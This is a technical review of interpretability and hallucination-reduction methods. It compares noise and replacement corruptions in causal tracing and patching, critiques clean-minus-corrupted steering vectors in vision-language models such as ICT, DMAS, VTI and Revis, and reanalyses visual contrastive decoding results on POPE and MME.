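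Zhang and Nanda either added noise to the embedding of the second "John" or replaced that name with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table includes KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from that of the clean run.

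| Measure | Detected with both corruptions | With noise only | With replacement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | 3.0 | none |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 0.10 | 8.10, 9.9 |

The disagreement depends heavily on the measure. With logit difference, the two lists differ by a single head.

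One of the mismatches under probability comes from a low starting probability, not from strange inputs. Head 11.10 works against the right answer, so restoring it should lower the probability of "Mary". After replacement, that probability is only 0.03, and the measured fall of 0.022 was smaller than the fall of about 0.027 required for detection. After noise, the probability is 0.13, which leaves more room for a fall. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference partly for this reason.

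The choice of word to corrupt mattered more than the choice between noise and replacement. When the first "John" and "Mary" were corrupted instead, both methods detected the same five heads by logit difference: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7 and 11.10. Two of these, 9.6 and 10.0, copy the answer to the output, but no combination of corruption method and measure had detected them when the second "John" was corrupted.

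The two methods agreed much less on a task about years. The prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 45. Replacement changed "45" to "01". By logit difference, both methods detected heads 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4, but noise also detected five others and replacement two others. The replacement results fit earlier studies of the task better, but those studies had used the same replacement, which makes the better fit less convincing.

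### Signs that noise breaks the mechanism

The most specific evidence against using noise concerns head 0.10. On clean prompts, this head attends from the second "John" to the first and detects that the name is repeated, which helps the model answer. But when Zhang and Nanda restored the head's clean output in the noised run, the model did worse, so a helpful head appeared harmful. This error did not occur with replacement. Noise had largely removed the head's usual attention pattern, probably because a head in the first layer receives the noisy embedding directly.

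They also examined the name-mover heads, which copy whichever name they attend to. On clean prompts these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Replacement kept this pattern and only switched the roles of the names. Noise split the attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John".

Next they restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do. This recovered 104% of the logit difference after replacement and 49% after noise. The name movers' attention returned almost to normal after replacement but not after noise.

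Zhang and Nanda suspect from this that noise puts the model out-of-distribution, so that later layers malfunction rather than just lack the name. They call this evidence tentative. Missing information alone could explain the split attention, since a sentence with an unreadable giver has two plausible recipients. The failed repair is harder to explain that way, because restoring the same heads was enough when the name was replaced instead of noised.

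But noise does not always give the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda traced simple arithmetic in GPT-J by adding noise to the two numbers or replacing them with other random numbers. For addition and subtraction, replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. So a sharp peak is not a reliable sign of an artefact, and we can't tell from a difference in sharpness which corruption is better. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and only restored clean activations in corrupted runs.

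A later test outside language supports the worry about unfamiliar inputs. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Gaussian noise at every level tried, from 0.05 to 2 times the natural spread of the data, made the network confidently predict one class. If the noise had only removed information, the network should have become less certain. The paper recommends corruptions that produce realistic inputs. Its result may not carry over to language models, because the data were unusually uniform and the network was not trained on altered examples.

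### Restoring and damaging answer different questions

Causal tracing only restores activations, so it tests whether they are sufficient for the answer, not whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring activations "denoising" and damaging a clean run "noising", even when the corrupted run is made by replacing tokens instead of adding noise.

They illustrate the difference with an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of two random words.

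| Component | Restore it in the corrupted run | Damage it in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Head that copies "Nobel" | "Prize" does not return | "Prize" disappears |
| Embedding of "Peace" | "Prize" does not return | "Prize" disappears |
| Neuron that combines the words | "Prize" returns | "Prize" disappears |

Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron succeeds because its clean value already reflects both words. A researcher who only restored activations would find the neuron but miss the components that provide its input.

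The same caution applies to the site in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. An activation there contains the results of every earlier layer at that token, plus information that attention has moved from earlier tokens. A strong indirect effect shows that enough information has accumulated there to restore the answer. It does not show that the model stores the fact there, or that the components that assembled the information are unimportant.

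Damaging components can also miss important ones when a network contains backups. If either of two heads can supply the answer, restoring one is enough to recover it, but damaging one changes little because the other compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components make up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that normally adds 10 points to a logit would appear to add only 3.

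The source of the inserted activations matters too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares zeros, averages, noise and activations from other real inputs. It describes real activations as probably the most principled choice, because they occur naturally and the researcher can choose the inputs to control for confounding properties.

### What replacement hides

As with the Merkel and Biden prompts, replacement misses whatever the two prompts have in common. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji are both famous buildings, and the answer to both questions is a city. If middle layers recall that the subject is a landmark or that the answer should be a city, restoring those properties after replacement has no effect, because replacement never removed them. Noise disrupts them along with the building's identity. Some of the noise peak's extra height could therefore reflect real recall that replacement can't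 detect.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, shows how much a difference vector depends on which part of the prompt is replaced. It corrupts prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" by changing either the word, as in "The number of a's in ada is", or the letter, as in "The number of p's in apple is". Both changes turn the correct answer from 1 to 2. But the difference vector for the changed word omits information about which letter to count, and the vector for the changed letter omits information about how "apple" is spelled, so neither contains everything the model needs for counting. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several corrupted prompts for this reason.

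Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, raise a different objection. Replacing a value in a network can do harm by deleting useful information, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, or by inserting false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. An activation from the Kinkakuji prompt, placed in the Eiffel Tower run, deletes "Eiffel Tower" but also inserts "Kinkakuji". Random noise inserts no particular landmark, but it can conflict with the rest of the input in ways that never occurred in training, which they also count as spoofing.

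Their alternative replaces the value with a constant, the same for every input, chosen to harm the model's predictions as little as possible. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so it deletes as much as a random value drawn independently of the input would. It also can't do more damage on average. If g(a) is the expected loss after inserting the value a, and a* is the value that minimises it, then for any random value A that is independent of the input,

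g(a*) ≤ E[g(A)],

because an average can't be lower than the minimum. Li and Janson attribute any excess loss from A to spoofing.

They tried this on the name task in GPT-2 Small. For the median component, substituting the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as substituting zeros, 17.7% as much as an activation from a random other prompt, and 88.9% as much as an activation from a matched prompt with different names. Matched replacement therefore caused little excess damage, which supports Zhang and Nanda's preference for it. But the matched prompts relied on the task's rigid structure. Li and Janson point out that for many behaviours a suitable partner prompt is hard or impossible to find, and that constructing one involves subjective choices.

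### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used Gaussian noise much recently, but it is still common in studies of factual recall. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, used noise with three times the spread of the embeddings to trace how irrelevant text affects answers in Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia. *PRISM Edit* (2026) also used Gaussian noise, to trace 500 facts that change over time in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, applied noise to passages that describe a source's methods and statistics, to test how these affect a Qwen model's trust in the source. These passages are much longer than a name, so the noise can disrupt more besides the property of interest.

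Other researchers have moved to realistic corruptions. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) avoids noise because of the out-of-distribution problem, citing Zhang and Nanda. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition to locate mechanisms in language models, where all the evaluations use fixed replacement inputs. The patching experiments in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also use fixed replacement inputs, with pairs of factual prompts run on Llama 3.1 and Qwen models.

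No published study seems to have repeated the 145-pair comparison on the large language models of 2026, but some recent ones test parts of the question. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. With noise at three times the embedding spread, it found the strongest effect in early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, both in these models and in ordinary ones. A gradient-based method, which estimates how small changes in an activation would affect the output, identified the same site. Disabling feed-forward layers confirmed that the early to middle ones mattered most. This agreement makes it unlikely that the site is only an artefact of noise, but it doesn't show that noise measures the size of the effect correctly.

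Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used the same noise level on mixture-of-experts models. Each feed-forward layer in these models contains many smaller networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. In Qwen3-30B, they selected layer 44 of 48 and one expert within it, this time at the last position of the prompt. Restoring that expert's output still helped when they later changed the noise level. But they kept the layer and expert fixed, so this check can't show whether a different noise level would have led them to choose another site. They also included only facts for which the noise lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5, and drew the noise once per fact, whereas Meng and colleagues drew it ten times.

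Their most useful control was to swap difference vectors between facts. They took the expert's output on the clean prompt minus its output on the noised prompt and added this difference back to the noised run. The difference from the same fact raised the logit of the true answer, relative to a chosen wrong answer, by 0.463 on average. The difference from another fact lowered it by 0.032. If the vectors had contained only a general signal that the input was undamaged, any fact's vector should have worked about equally well, so they must contain information about the particular fact.

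The control can't rule out that the vector also contains confidence or familiarity, because a component that raised the logits of the true and wrong answers equally would leave the logit difference unchanged, whichever fact it came from. Lu and colleagues found that the matching vector raised the true answer's probability in 67.2% of cases but never made that answer the model's first choice.

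## How are "visual perception" vectors built, and what do they change?

In vision-language models, researchers use difference vectors mainly to steer the model, aiming to make it attend more to the image. *ICT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to images and steers attention heads in the language model away from the noisy copies. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (DMAS) does much the same but changes the text along with the image. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* introduced VTI (Visual and Textual Intervention), which steers the image encoder towards masked copies. VTI also uses a separate text vector made from correct and incorrect captions of the same undamaged image.

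| | ICT | DMAS visual vector | VTI image vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Noise on the whole picture, or on one object | Noise on the whole picture | 50 random masks per image, averaged |
| Text in the two runs | The same object name | Present objects with the clean image, absent objects with the noisy one | None |
| Site | Attention heads of the language model, last token | Attention heads of the language model, last token | Every layer and position of the image encoder |
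| Choice of heads | Best at telling clean from noisy images | Largest difference in activation | None |
| Direction of steering | Away from the corrupted copy | Away from the corrupted copy | Towards the corrupted copies |

### ICT: one object name, two images

Chen and colleagues took 1,500 POPE questions with the answer "yes", so each names an object in the picture. They replaced each question with "What is it in the image?", followed by the object's name. LLaVA-1.5 processed this text once with the clean picture and once with a noisy copy. At the last token, they recorded the outputs of all 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and averaged the differences between the two runs, which gives one vector per head. They built a second set of vectors from copies with noise only on the named object, which a separate detection model located.

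To choose which heads to steer, they trained a classifier on each head's outputs to tell clean pictures from noisy ones, and kept the heads whose classifiers were most accurate. They tried steering four different numbers of heads, from 32 to 256, at four strengths, and used the best combination.

Both runs use the same text, so differences in wording cancel. Using only "yes" questions is a weakness, though, because the effect of the object's presence may not cancel. In the earlier example, pictures with and without a dog contributed +4 and −4, which averaged to about zero. With only "yes" questions, every pair contributes +4, so the average can contain a push towards "the named object is here". Steering then applies that push even when the object is absent.

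Choosing heads by how accurately they separate clean from noisy pictures adds another bias, because it favours heads that detect noise. A head that responded only to grain would separate them perfectly, whatever the pictures showed. If a head carries the object's identity, its output varies from picture to picture, which makes the separation harder. For noise on the whole picture, the most accurate heads were mostly in early layers, such as 4 and 10. For noise on one object, they were mostly in later layers, such as 20 and 22, so the object-level vectors may carry more of the picture's content.

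ICT raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 90.1% on POPE questions about COCO photographs with randomly chosen absent objects. Across nine POPE subsets, the average gain in F1 was 6.6 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.2 for Qwen-VL. The vectors came from the "yes" questions of one of these subsets, but that overlap explains little of the improvement, because LLaVA-1.5 still gained 6.2 points on the six subsets from other datasets.

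Chen and colleagues also added LLaVA-1.5's vectors to Qwen-VL. Accuracy on the GQA dataset rose by 4.6 points, compared with 5.8 for Qwen-VL's own vectors. They take this as a sign of a universal direction towards visual information. But the two language models were trained separately, so the hundredth number in a given head's output doesn't mean the same thing in both. Since LLaVA-1.5's vectors still produced about four fifths of the gain, much of the gain may not depend on the direction. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this.

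### DMAS: the object list changes with the image

DMAS pairs the clean image with a list of the objects present, supplied by an object detector. It pairs the noisy copy with a list of an equal number of absent objects from the same categories. Like ICT, it takes the difference from the attention heads at the last token.

If h(image, list) is the activation for one combination, the difference splits exactly into two parts:

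h(clean, present) − h(noisy, absent) = [h(clean, present) − h(noisy, present)] + [h(noisy, present) − h(noisy, absent)].

The first bracket is the effect of noise with the text held fixed, which is what ICT measures. The second bracket keeps the noisy image fixed. It can reflect whether the sentence is true, as far as the noisy image still shows it, and whether the objects belong together. A fork, a knife and a table come from one real scene, while objects drawn at random often make a less likely combination. Part of the "visual perception" vector may therefore reflect how plausible the combination is from the text alone, which is close to the language prior that the method is supposed to counteract.

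*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering* reports one test that varies the text. When the absent objects came from any category instead of the same one, all four scores on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, stayed identical to the second decimal, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object was 31.2% instead of 30.8%. The type of false list therefore matters little, but both versions still pair the noisy image with a false list. The paper reports no comparison with a vector built from pairs that use the same list for both images.

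DMAS selects the heads with the largest differences in activation, and in LLaVA-1.5 these were concentrated in layer 31. ICT ranks heads by classification accuracy, and it picked out layers 4 and 10 in the same model, also with noise on the whole image. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, so ranking by size favours those layers, unlike ranking by accuracy. The apparent location of "visual perception" in the network depends heavily on how researchers rank the heads.

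The full method adds a second kind of vector, for truthfulness, made from right and wrong answers about undamaged images. It stores one such vector for each of four groups of questions and uses the one closest to the question at hand. Results on LLaVA-1.5 show what each kind contributes:

| Vectors used | Captions with a hallucinated object | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 75.08% |
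| Visual only | 42.4% | 81.40% |
| Truthfulness only | 34.2% | 81.67% |
| Both | 30.8% | 81.70% |

On POPE, each vector alone raised the score by over 6 points, but adding the visual vector to the truthfulness vector raised it by only another 0.03. If the two corrected different errors, their gains would add up. Either they correct the same errors, or most of the improvement comes from something all three steered setups share, such as a way of choosing words that differs from the baseline's.

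### VTI: towards the masked images

VTI's image vector involves no text, because it acts inside the image encoder, before the language model. For each of 50 images, the method makes 50 copies with different random masks and averages the encoder's activations over the copies. It then subtracts the activation for the original image. With m masked copies x′₁ to x′ₘ, this gives

(1/m) × [h(x′₁) + … + h(x′ₘ)] − h(x) = −(1/m) × {[h(x) − h(x′₁)] + … + [h(x) − h(x′ₘ)]}.

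The right-hand side is the ordinary difference vector, averaged over the copies, with its sign reversed. The method takes the first principal component across the 50 images and adds it with a positive strength, which moves the encoder towards the masked copies. (A principal component has no sign of its own, since u and −u describe the same line, but the paper's formula and explanation both give this direction.)

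The reason for this choice is stability. Disturbing images slightly made about 15% of the encoder's features vary a lot. Averaging the features over many disturbed copies of an image reduced hallucination, and using more copies reduced it further, but a single noisy copy increased it. The vector is meant to reproduce the benefit of averaging without running the encoder many times.

The paper describes masking "a few patches", but its stated mask ratio is 0.99, which would leave only about 1% of each copy visible. At that ratio, a given patch has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of being visible in at least one of 50 copies. Most of the image would therefore never enter the average, and the vector would point from a full image towards an almost empty one.

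Adding VTI's image vector alone, which points from clean to corrupted inputs, lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 51.0% to 43.2%. The captions also mentioned more of the objects that were present (78.6%, up from 75.2%). If clean minus corrupted were the direction of perception in the encoder, adding this vector should have made the model see less. In ICT and DMAS, by contrast, reversing the vectors lowered F1. These results don't contradict each other, since the vectors act in different parts of the model, but they show that a lower hallucination score can follow a step in either direction along a corruption. VTI tested only positive strengths, so it is unknown whether the opposite step in the encoder would also have helped.

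### More perception or more "yes" answers

POPE scores can separate better perception from a greater readiness to say "yes", provided that both kinds of error are visible. Half of the questions concern absent objects, so

accuracy = ½ × [recall + (1 − f)],

where f is the share of absent objects for which the model wrongly answers "yes". It follows that f = recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy. The table applies this to the average results for the full DMAS method, with both kinds of vector.

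| Model and dataset | Precision | Recall | Absent objects reported (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 88.0% → 87.2% | 72.8% → 86.6% | 10% → 13% |
| Qwen-VL, COCO | 93.3% → 87.9% | 72.7% → 87.3% | 5% → 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 79.3% → 83.9% | 79.1% → 87.5% | 21% → 17% |
| Qwen-VL, GQA | 81.5% → 85.2% | 71.4% → 83.5% | 16% → 15% |

On COCO, the whole gain is in recall. Both models missed far fewer objects but reported more that weren't there, which is what a shift towards "yes" would produce. The unsteered models answered "yes" too rarely, so such a shift raises accuracy without improving perception, as it did when Bendre and colleagues added a constant. On GQA, both kinds of error became rarer, which a shift alone can't produce.

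Switching from sampling to greedy decoding removes errors of both kinds if the model usually prefers the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80%. With sampling, it draws its answer at random according to the probabilities, so it is wrong one time in five. With greedy decoding, it always takes the likeliest answer, so it is always right. DMAS ran at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, but its detailed POPE results for unsteered LLaVA-1.5 are identical to those that Chen and colleagues label as direct sampling. ICT has the same mismatch, since its supplement specifies greedy search for the experiments.

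The effect of this mismatch is clearest on MME. DMAS's main result is a gain of 94.66 points for LLaVA-1.5, from 565.33 to 659.99. When the unsteered model was also run with greedy decoding, it scored 604.99, which reduces the gain to 55 points. About two fifths of the reported gain therefore came from the weaker baseline. The remaining gain is still substantial, but it comes from the visual and truthfulness vectors together. It was also smaller on newer models, at 20 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 15 for InternVL3.

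Tuning may have helped as well. The three COCO subsets appear to ask the same questions about present objects, because unsteered LLaVA-1.5 has a recall of 72.8% on each. One vector at one strength should therefore produce nearly the same recall on all three. With DMAS, recall was 90.0% on the random subset, 85.0% on the popular one and 84.7% on the adversarial one. The researchers chose the strengths and the number of heads by grid search, and these figures suggest they did so separately for each subset. A stronger push towards "yes" causes the fewest errors on the random subset, because its absent objects are the easiest to recognise as absent.

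Other teams' results with greedy baselines are less favourable. *Revis*, which proposes a competing method, found that VTI lowered LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy from 87.7% to 87.6% on the random subset and from 83.2% to 81.8% on the adversarial one. The VTI paper reported gains of 6.0 and 6.5 points on the same subsets, but from lower baselines of 83.5% and 76.0%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, reran ICT with greedy decoding and found that it made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" less often. On the popular COCO subset, precision rose from 79.2% to 94.4% and recall fell from 90.1% to 76.3%. The share of "yes" answers, which on a balanced test is recall / (2 × precision), fell from 57% to 40%. Building the vector from "yes" questions therefore doesn't reliably produce more "yes" answers. Unsteered LLaVA-1.5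 was also much more likely to answer "yes" here than in the *Revis* experiments, where its recall was 78.4%. Both teams used greedy decoding, so something else in the set-up, perhaps the wording of the prompt, caused this difference.

One result from the same reruns is evidence against a fixed bias towards "yes" or "no". With Qwen-VL, ICT lowered recall on the popular COCO subset from 83.0% to 79.5% but raised it on the popular GQA subset from 50.5% to 77.9%. If the vector and strength were the same for both datasets, a constant push towards one answer could not have caused both changes, but making the model rely more on the picture could have. However, the 50.5% baseline is suspiciously low, because it means the model missed half of the objects present, and DMAS lists a recall of 71.4% for unsteered Qwen-VL on GQA.

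### Shorter captions

Zhang and colleagues argue that steering vectors are entangled, meaning that they change how a model writes as well as how much it hallucinates. They write the difference between clean and corrupted activations as

d = Δ(hallucination) + Δ(other),

where the second term covers changes such as caption length and choice of words. This is a definition and not a measurement, because any vector can be written as such a sum. Their evidence comes from the model's behaviour when they steer it.

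When LLaVA-1.5 described 1,000 images in detail, VTI reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 48.8% to 40.7%, but it also reduced average length from 98.7 to 80.3. When the model was given a fixed caption, VTI consistently narrowed the gap at each step between the logit of the most likely ordinary token and that of the end token, which finishes the answer. This made the model more likely to stop. Applying VTI more strongly further reduced both hallucination and caption length.

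A rough calculation suggests that shorter captions could account for most of the drop in the share of captions with hallucinated objects. If hallucinated objects appear independently and at a constant rate per word, the share of captions without any is e^(−rate × length). Without VTI, that share was 51.2%, which corresponds to an average of 0.67 hallucinated objects per caption. Cutting the length to 80.3 words reduces the average to 0.54, and 42.0% of captions would then contain at least one. The observed figure was 40.7%. Shortening may not explain the whole drop, because the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated also fell, from 13.4% to 12.0%.

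The original VTI results look better by the same calculation. The researchers chose strengths that kept caption lengths similar, and the image vector alone shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions from 102.2 to 93.4. That shortening should lower the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 51.0% to about 48%, but the observed share was 43.2%. So at moderate strength, VTI seems to do more than end captions early.

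Zhang and colleagues don't specify which VTI vector they ran, and their description doesn't fully match either one. They attribute the shorter captions to random damage to the image, which only the image vector involves. But their formula adds the vector to the layers of the language model, where VTI uses its text vector. They also subtract corrupted from clean, while VTI's image vector does the reverse. Their result shows that VTI as they ran it shortens captions, but not that a difference between clean and masked images causes this.

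ICT did not shorten captions in their reruns. With LLaVA-1.5, the average length rose slightly, to 101.2, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 48.8% to 51.0%, so a vector that improves yes/no answers does not necessarily improve descriptions. With Qwen-VL, the share of captions with a hallucinated object barely changed, but the proportion of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 14.3% to 11.4%.

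### Overlap with the language prior

*Revis* also criticises VTI, and says in its analysis section that it tests the text vector. On Qwen2.5-VL, this vector reduced the share of short captions with a hallucinated object from 14% to 9%, but the score on MM-Vet, a test of general image skills, fell from 70.18 to 56.38. The paper's main results give the same 56.38 for VTI but describe it as steering both the encoder and the language model. Either way, the text vector was used, and it compares captions of undamaged images, so the drop can't count as evidence against the image vector alone.

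The more relevant evidence is a vector that *Revis* builds by removing the image. The model processes a correct caption with and without the image, and the average difference in activations at the end token is the raw visual vector. The text is the same in both runs, which avoids the problem in DMAS. For comparison, *Revis* also builds a language-prior vector. It runs the model without an image and subtracts the activation for a refusal, such as "I don't see any image here", from the activation for a hallucinated caption.

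These two vectors pointed in much the same direction in deep layers. Adding the raw visual vector to the model reduced hallucination at low strength, but performance quickly got worse above a strength of 0.5. At about 0.7, the model repeated itself endlessly or produced nothing. Its hallucination score then fell to zero, because an empty caption contains no false objects.

The paper concludes that the visual vector is entangled with the language prior and that amplifying the shared part causes the collapse. The overlap shows that removing the image changes more than visual information. But the language-prior vector is a mixture too, because a caption and a refusal differ in topic, length and wording as well as in whether the model is guessing. The shared part could reflect any of these differences. The collapse is also weak evidence for the paper's explanation, since DMAS's scores fell sharply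 at high strength as well.

### Proposed repairs

MESA, a method from Zhang and colleagues, learns its own corruption instead of using noise or masks directly. A small network alters the visual tokens. It is trained to make the model's output probabilities resemble those for degraded images, including noisy, blurred, masked and scrambled ones, and those for no image. It is also trained to keep the probabilities of less likely words unchanged. The steering vector is the main direction of the difference between the original and altered activations.

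MESA reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 48.8% to 31.0%, while average caption length fell only from 98.7 to 93.5. By the calculation above, that change in length alone would lower the share to about 47%, so shorter captions don't explain most of the improvement.

It is less clear that MESA isolates hallucination. When Zhang and colleagues trained the small network on one goal at a time, the preservation goal produced a more effective vector (41.6%) than the hallucination goal (46.4%), even though a corruption trained only to leave the output unchanged should contain no direction specific to hallucination. The preservation goal also exempts the five most likely words, which hold about 84.5% of the probability. Degraded images probably make the model less certain among these words, and the training does not prevent the vector from capturing that change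 in confidence.

*Revis* uses orthogonal projection. If v is the raw visual vector and p the language-prior vector, the repaired vector is

v⊥ = v − [(v · p) / ‖p‖²] × p,

which is perpendicular to p. The operation removes one direction completely and leaves everything else in place. The noise vector from the earlier worked example shows what this means. It had 3 units of perception, 2 of confidence and 6 of familiarity, and a cosine of 0.43 with the perception axis. Projecting out confidence leaves (3, 0, 6), with a cosine of 3/√45, or 0.45. Familiarity still dominates, because nobody named it as a confound.

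Projecting out an impure estimate of the confound can make the vector a worse match for perception. Suppose the researcher's "confidence" vector is p = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which contains some perception. Then v · p = 3.4, and projecting p out of v leaves about (1.0, −0.7, 6). The cosine with perception falls to 0.16. The language-prior vector in *Revis* carries the same risk, since a caption and a refusal may also differ in features that the model uses to describe real images.

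After the projection, *Revis* could steer Qwen2.5-VL at a strength of 1.6 without collapse, and the MM-Vet score rose slightly, from 70.18 to 72.16. On POPE's random subset, accuracy rose from a greedy-decoding baseline of 89.3% to 91.9%. On the adversarial subset, recall rose from 79.9% to 86.4%, but the share of absent objects that the model reported as present also rose, from 5.7% to 10.8%. Out of 3,000 questions, the model found about 98 more objects and invented about 77 more. Even after the direction labeled as the language prior was removed, the vector still made the model more likely to say "yes".

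The caption results are ambiguous too. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 54% to 30%, but the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell only from 15.8% to 14.2%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the first figure fell from 31% to 25% and the second did not fall. Captions that mention fewer objects would produce this pattern. The test also used only 100 images, so the drop for Qwen2.5-VL is six captions.

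At a strength of 1.5, LLaVA-1.5 answered a request to describe a photograph with "image.jpg". *Revis* tentatively suggests that the repaired vector encodes the abstract idea of visual input. This is plausible because every pair compares a run with an image to one without, so averaging preserves the presence of an image and removes much of what any particular image shows.

*Steer Where It Matters* argues that the image matters for only a few words of an answer. This objection applies to averaging as well as to steering. If the image affected one word in ten, nine tenths of the words averaged into a difference vector would hardly depend on it. ICT and DMAS avoid this by taking their differences only at the last token, as VTI does for its text vector, but they still add a fixed vector throughout the answer. The objection does not apply directly to VTI's image vector, which acts before the language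 model writes any words.

*Revis* provides a partial test, because it steers only when an activation points too far away from the visual vector. Without this threshold, the vector repaired by projection still made LLaVA-1.5 repeat the word "until" endlessly. In LLaVA-NeXT, constant steering raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 30% to 34%, while selective steering lowered it to 26%. In Qwen2.5-VL, the threshold made almost no difference. Selective steering can thus prevent some of the damage, but it adds the same vector, including any confidence, familiarity or answer bias in it.

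## Does contrasting clean and degraded inputs detect when the model is wrong?

A steering vector is the same for every input, whether or not the model is about to make a mistake. Contrastive decoding computes a new difference for each word it generates, so in principle it could correct the model only when the model is wrong. It also acts on the output scores, so researchers can directly check how the subtraction affected each answer.

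### The reasoning behind the subtraction

Leng and colleagues named their version visual contrastive decoding, or VCD. Rearranging its formula gives

new logit = clean logit + α × gap,

where the gap is a word's logit on the clean image minus its logit on the noisy one, and α is usually 1.

The method assumes that noise worsens hallucination by making the model rely more on its language prior and on which objects tend to appear together in its training photographs. Leng and colleagues found that models given distorted images more often hallucinated common objects and objects that usually accompany a dining table. *MAD* (2026), a later variant, predicts a large gap in score between the clean and distorted runs for words that the image supports, and little gap for hallucinated words.

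Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between gaps matter. The subtraction changes the right answer's lead over a wrong one by

α × (gap of the right answer − gap of the wrong answer).

Subtracting the noisy run helps only if noise reduces support for the right answer more than for the wrong one. This is plausible when a model calls a black banana yellow, because the error comes from expecting bananas to be yellow. But if a model mistakes a coat stand for a person because of its outline, noise hides the outline and "person" loses support in the noisy run, so the subtraction makes the mistake more likely.

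The plausibility constraint, which discards words with less than a tenth of the top word's probability, can improve scores by itself. On a yes/no question, it removes the less likely answer if that answer's probability p is below 0.1 × (1 − p), or about 9.1%. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 assigns 8.8% to "Yes" when asked about a cell phone that isn't in the picture. A model that samples its answers would make this mistake about one time in eleven, but the constraint would prevent it even without any subtraction.

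Leng and colleagues compared VCD, including the constraint, with ordinary sampling without it, so their gains combine the effects of the contrast and the constraint. On the random COCO subset of POPE, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7%. On the adversarial subset it rose from 79.0% to 80.9%, but the model also reported more of the absent objects as present (22%, up from 15%). InstructBLIP, another early model, instead reported fewer absent objects on the random subset (10%, down from 18%) and found about as many present ones as before.

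### Gains on POPE without better perception

Yin and colleagues tested the subtraction separately by using greedy decoding, where the constraint can't improve accuracy because the most likely answer always passes it. They published accuracies and shares of "yes" answers, which together determine both rates in the table below.

| LLaVA-1.5, greedy decoding | COCO random: present objects found | COCO random: absent objects reported | GQA adversarial: present objects found | GQA adversarial: absent objects reported |
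|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 76.3% | 2.1% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| Noisy image | 54.9% | 1.5% | 62.8% | 19.8% |
| VCD | 85.0% | 7.8% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

The second row contradicts the method's premise that noise makes the model report more absent objects. Noise instead made LLaVA miss objects that were present and answer "no" more often, so subtracting the noisy run pushes the answer towards "yes". On COCO, where the model answered "yes" too rarely, this raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the GQA subset, where it already answered "yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

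A counting example suggests why noise has this effect. LLaVA wrongly answered that a picture contained four uncut fruits. As noise increased, its answer fell to three, two and then zero, so noise hid fruits without adding imaginary ones. With VCD, the model still answered four. Yin and colleagues argue that many hallucinations, like this one, occur because the model fails to connect a concept such as "uncut" to what is visible, and that a method aimed at the language prior can't correct them.

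They also built two methods unrelated to hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. With LLaVA-1.5, the second beat VCD by 1.0 to 1.7 points on all three COCO subsets. On the adversarial GQA subset it reduced accuracy, as VCD did.

Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of VCD's gain under sampling to the constraint, but their results support this only for some subsets. On the popular subset of GQA, the constraint alone raised LLaVA's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.6%, and VCD raised it to 78.7%. On the random subset of COCO, the constraint alone added 1.8 points, while VCD added 4.2. VCD also raised the share of "yes" answers on that subset from 39.8% to 46.4%, which probably explains much of the gain beyond the constraint's.

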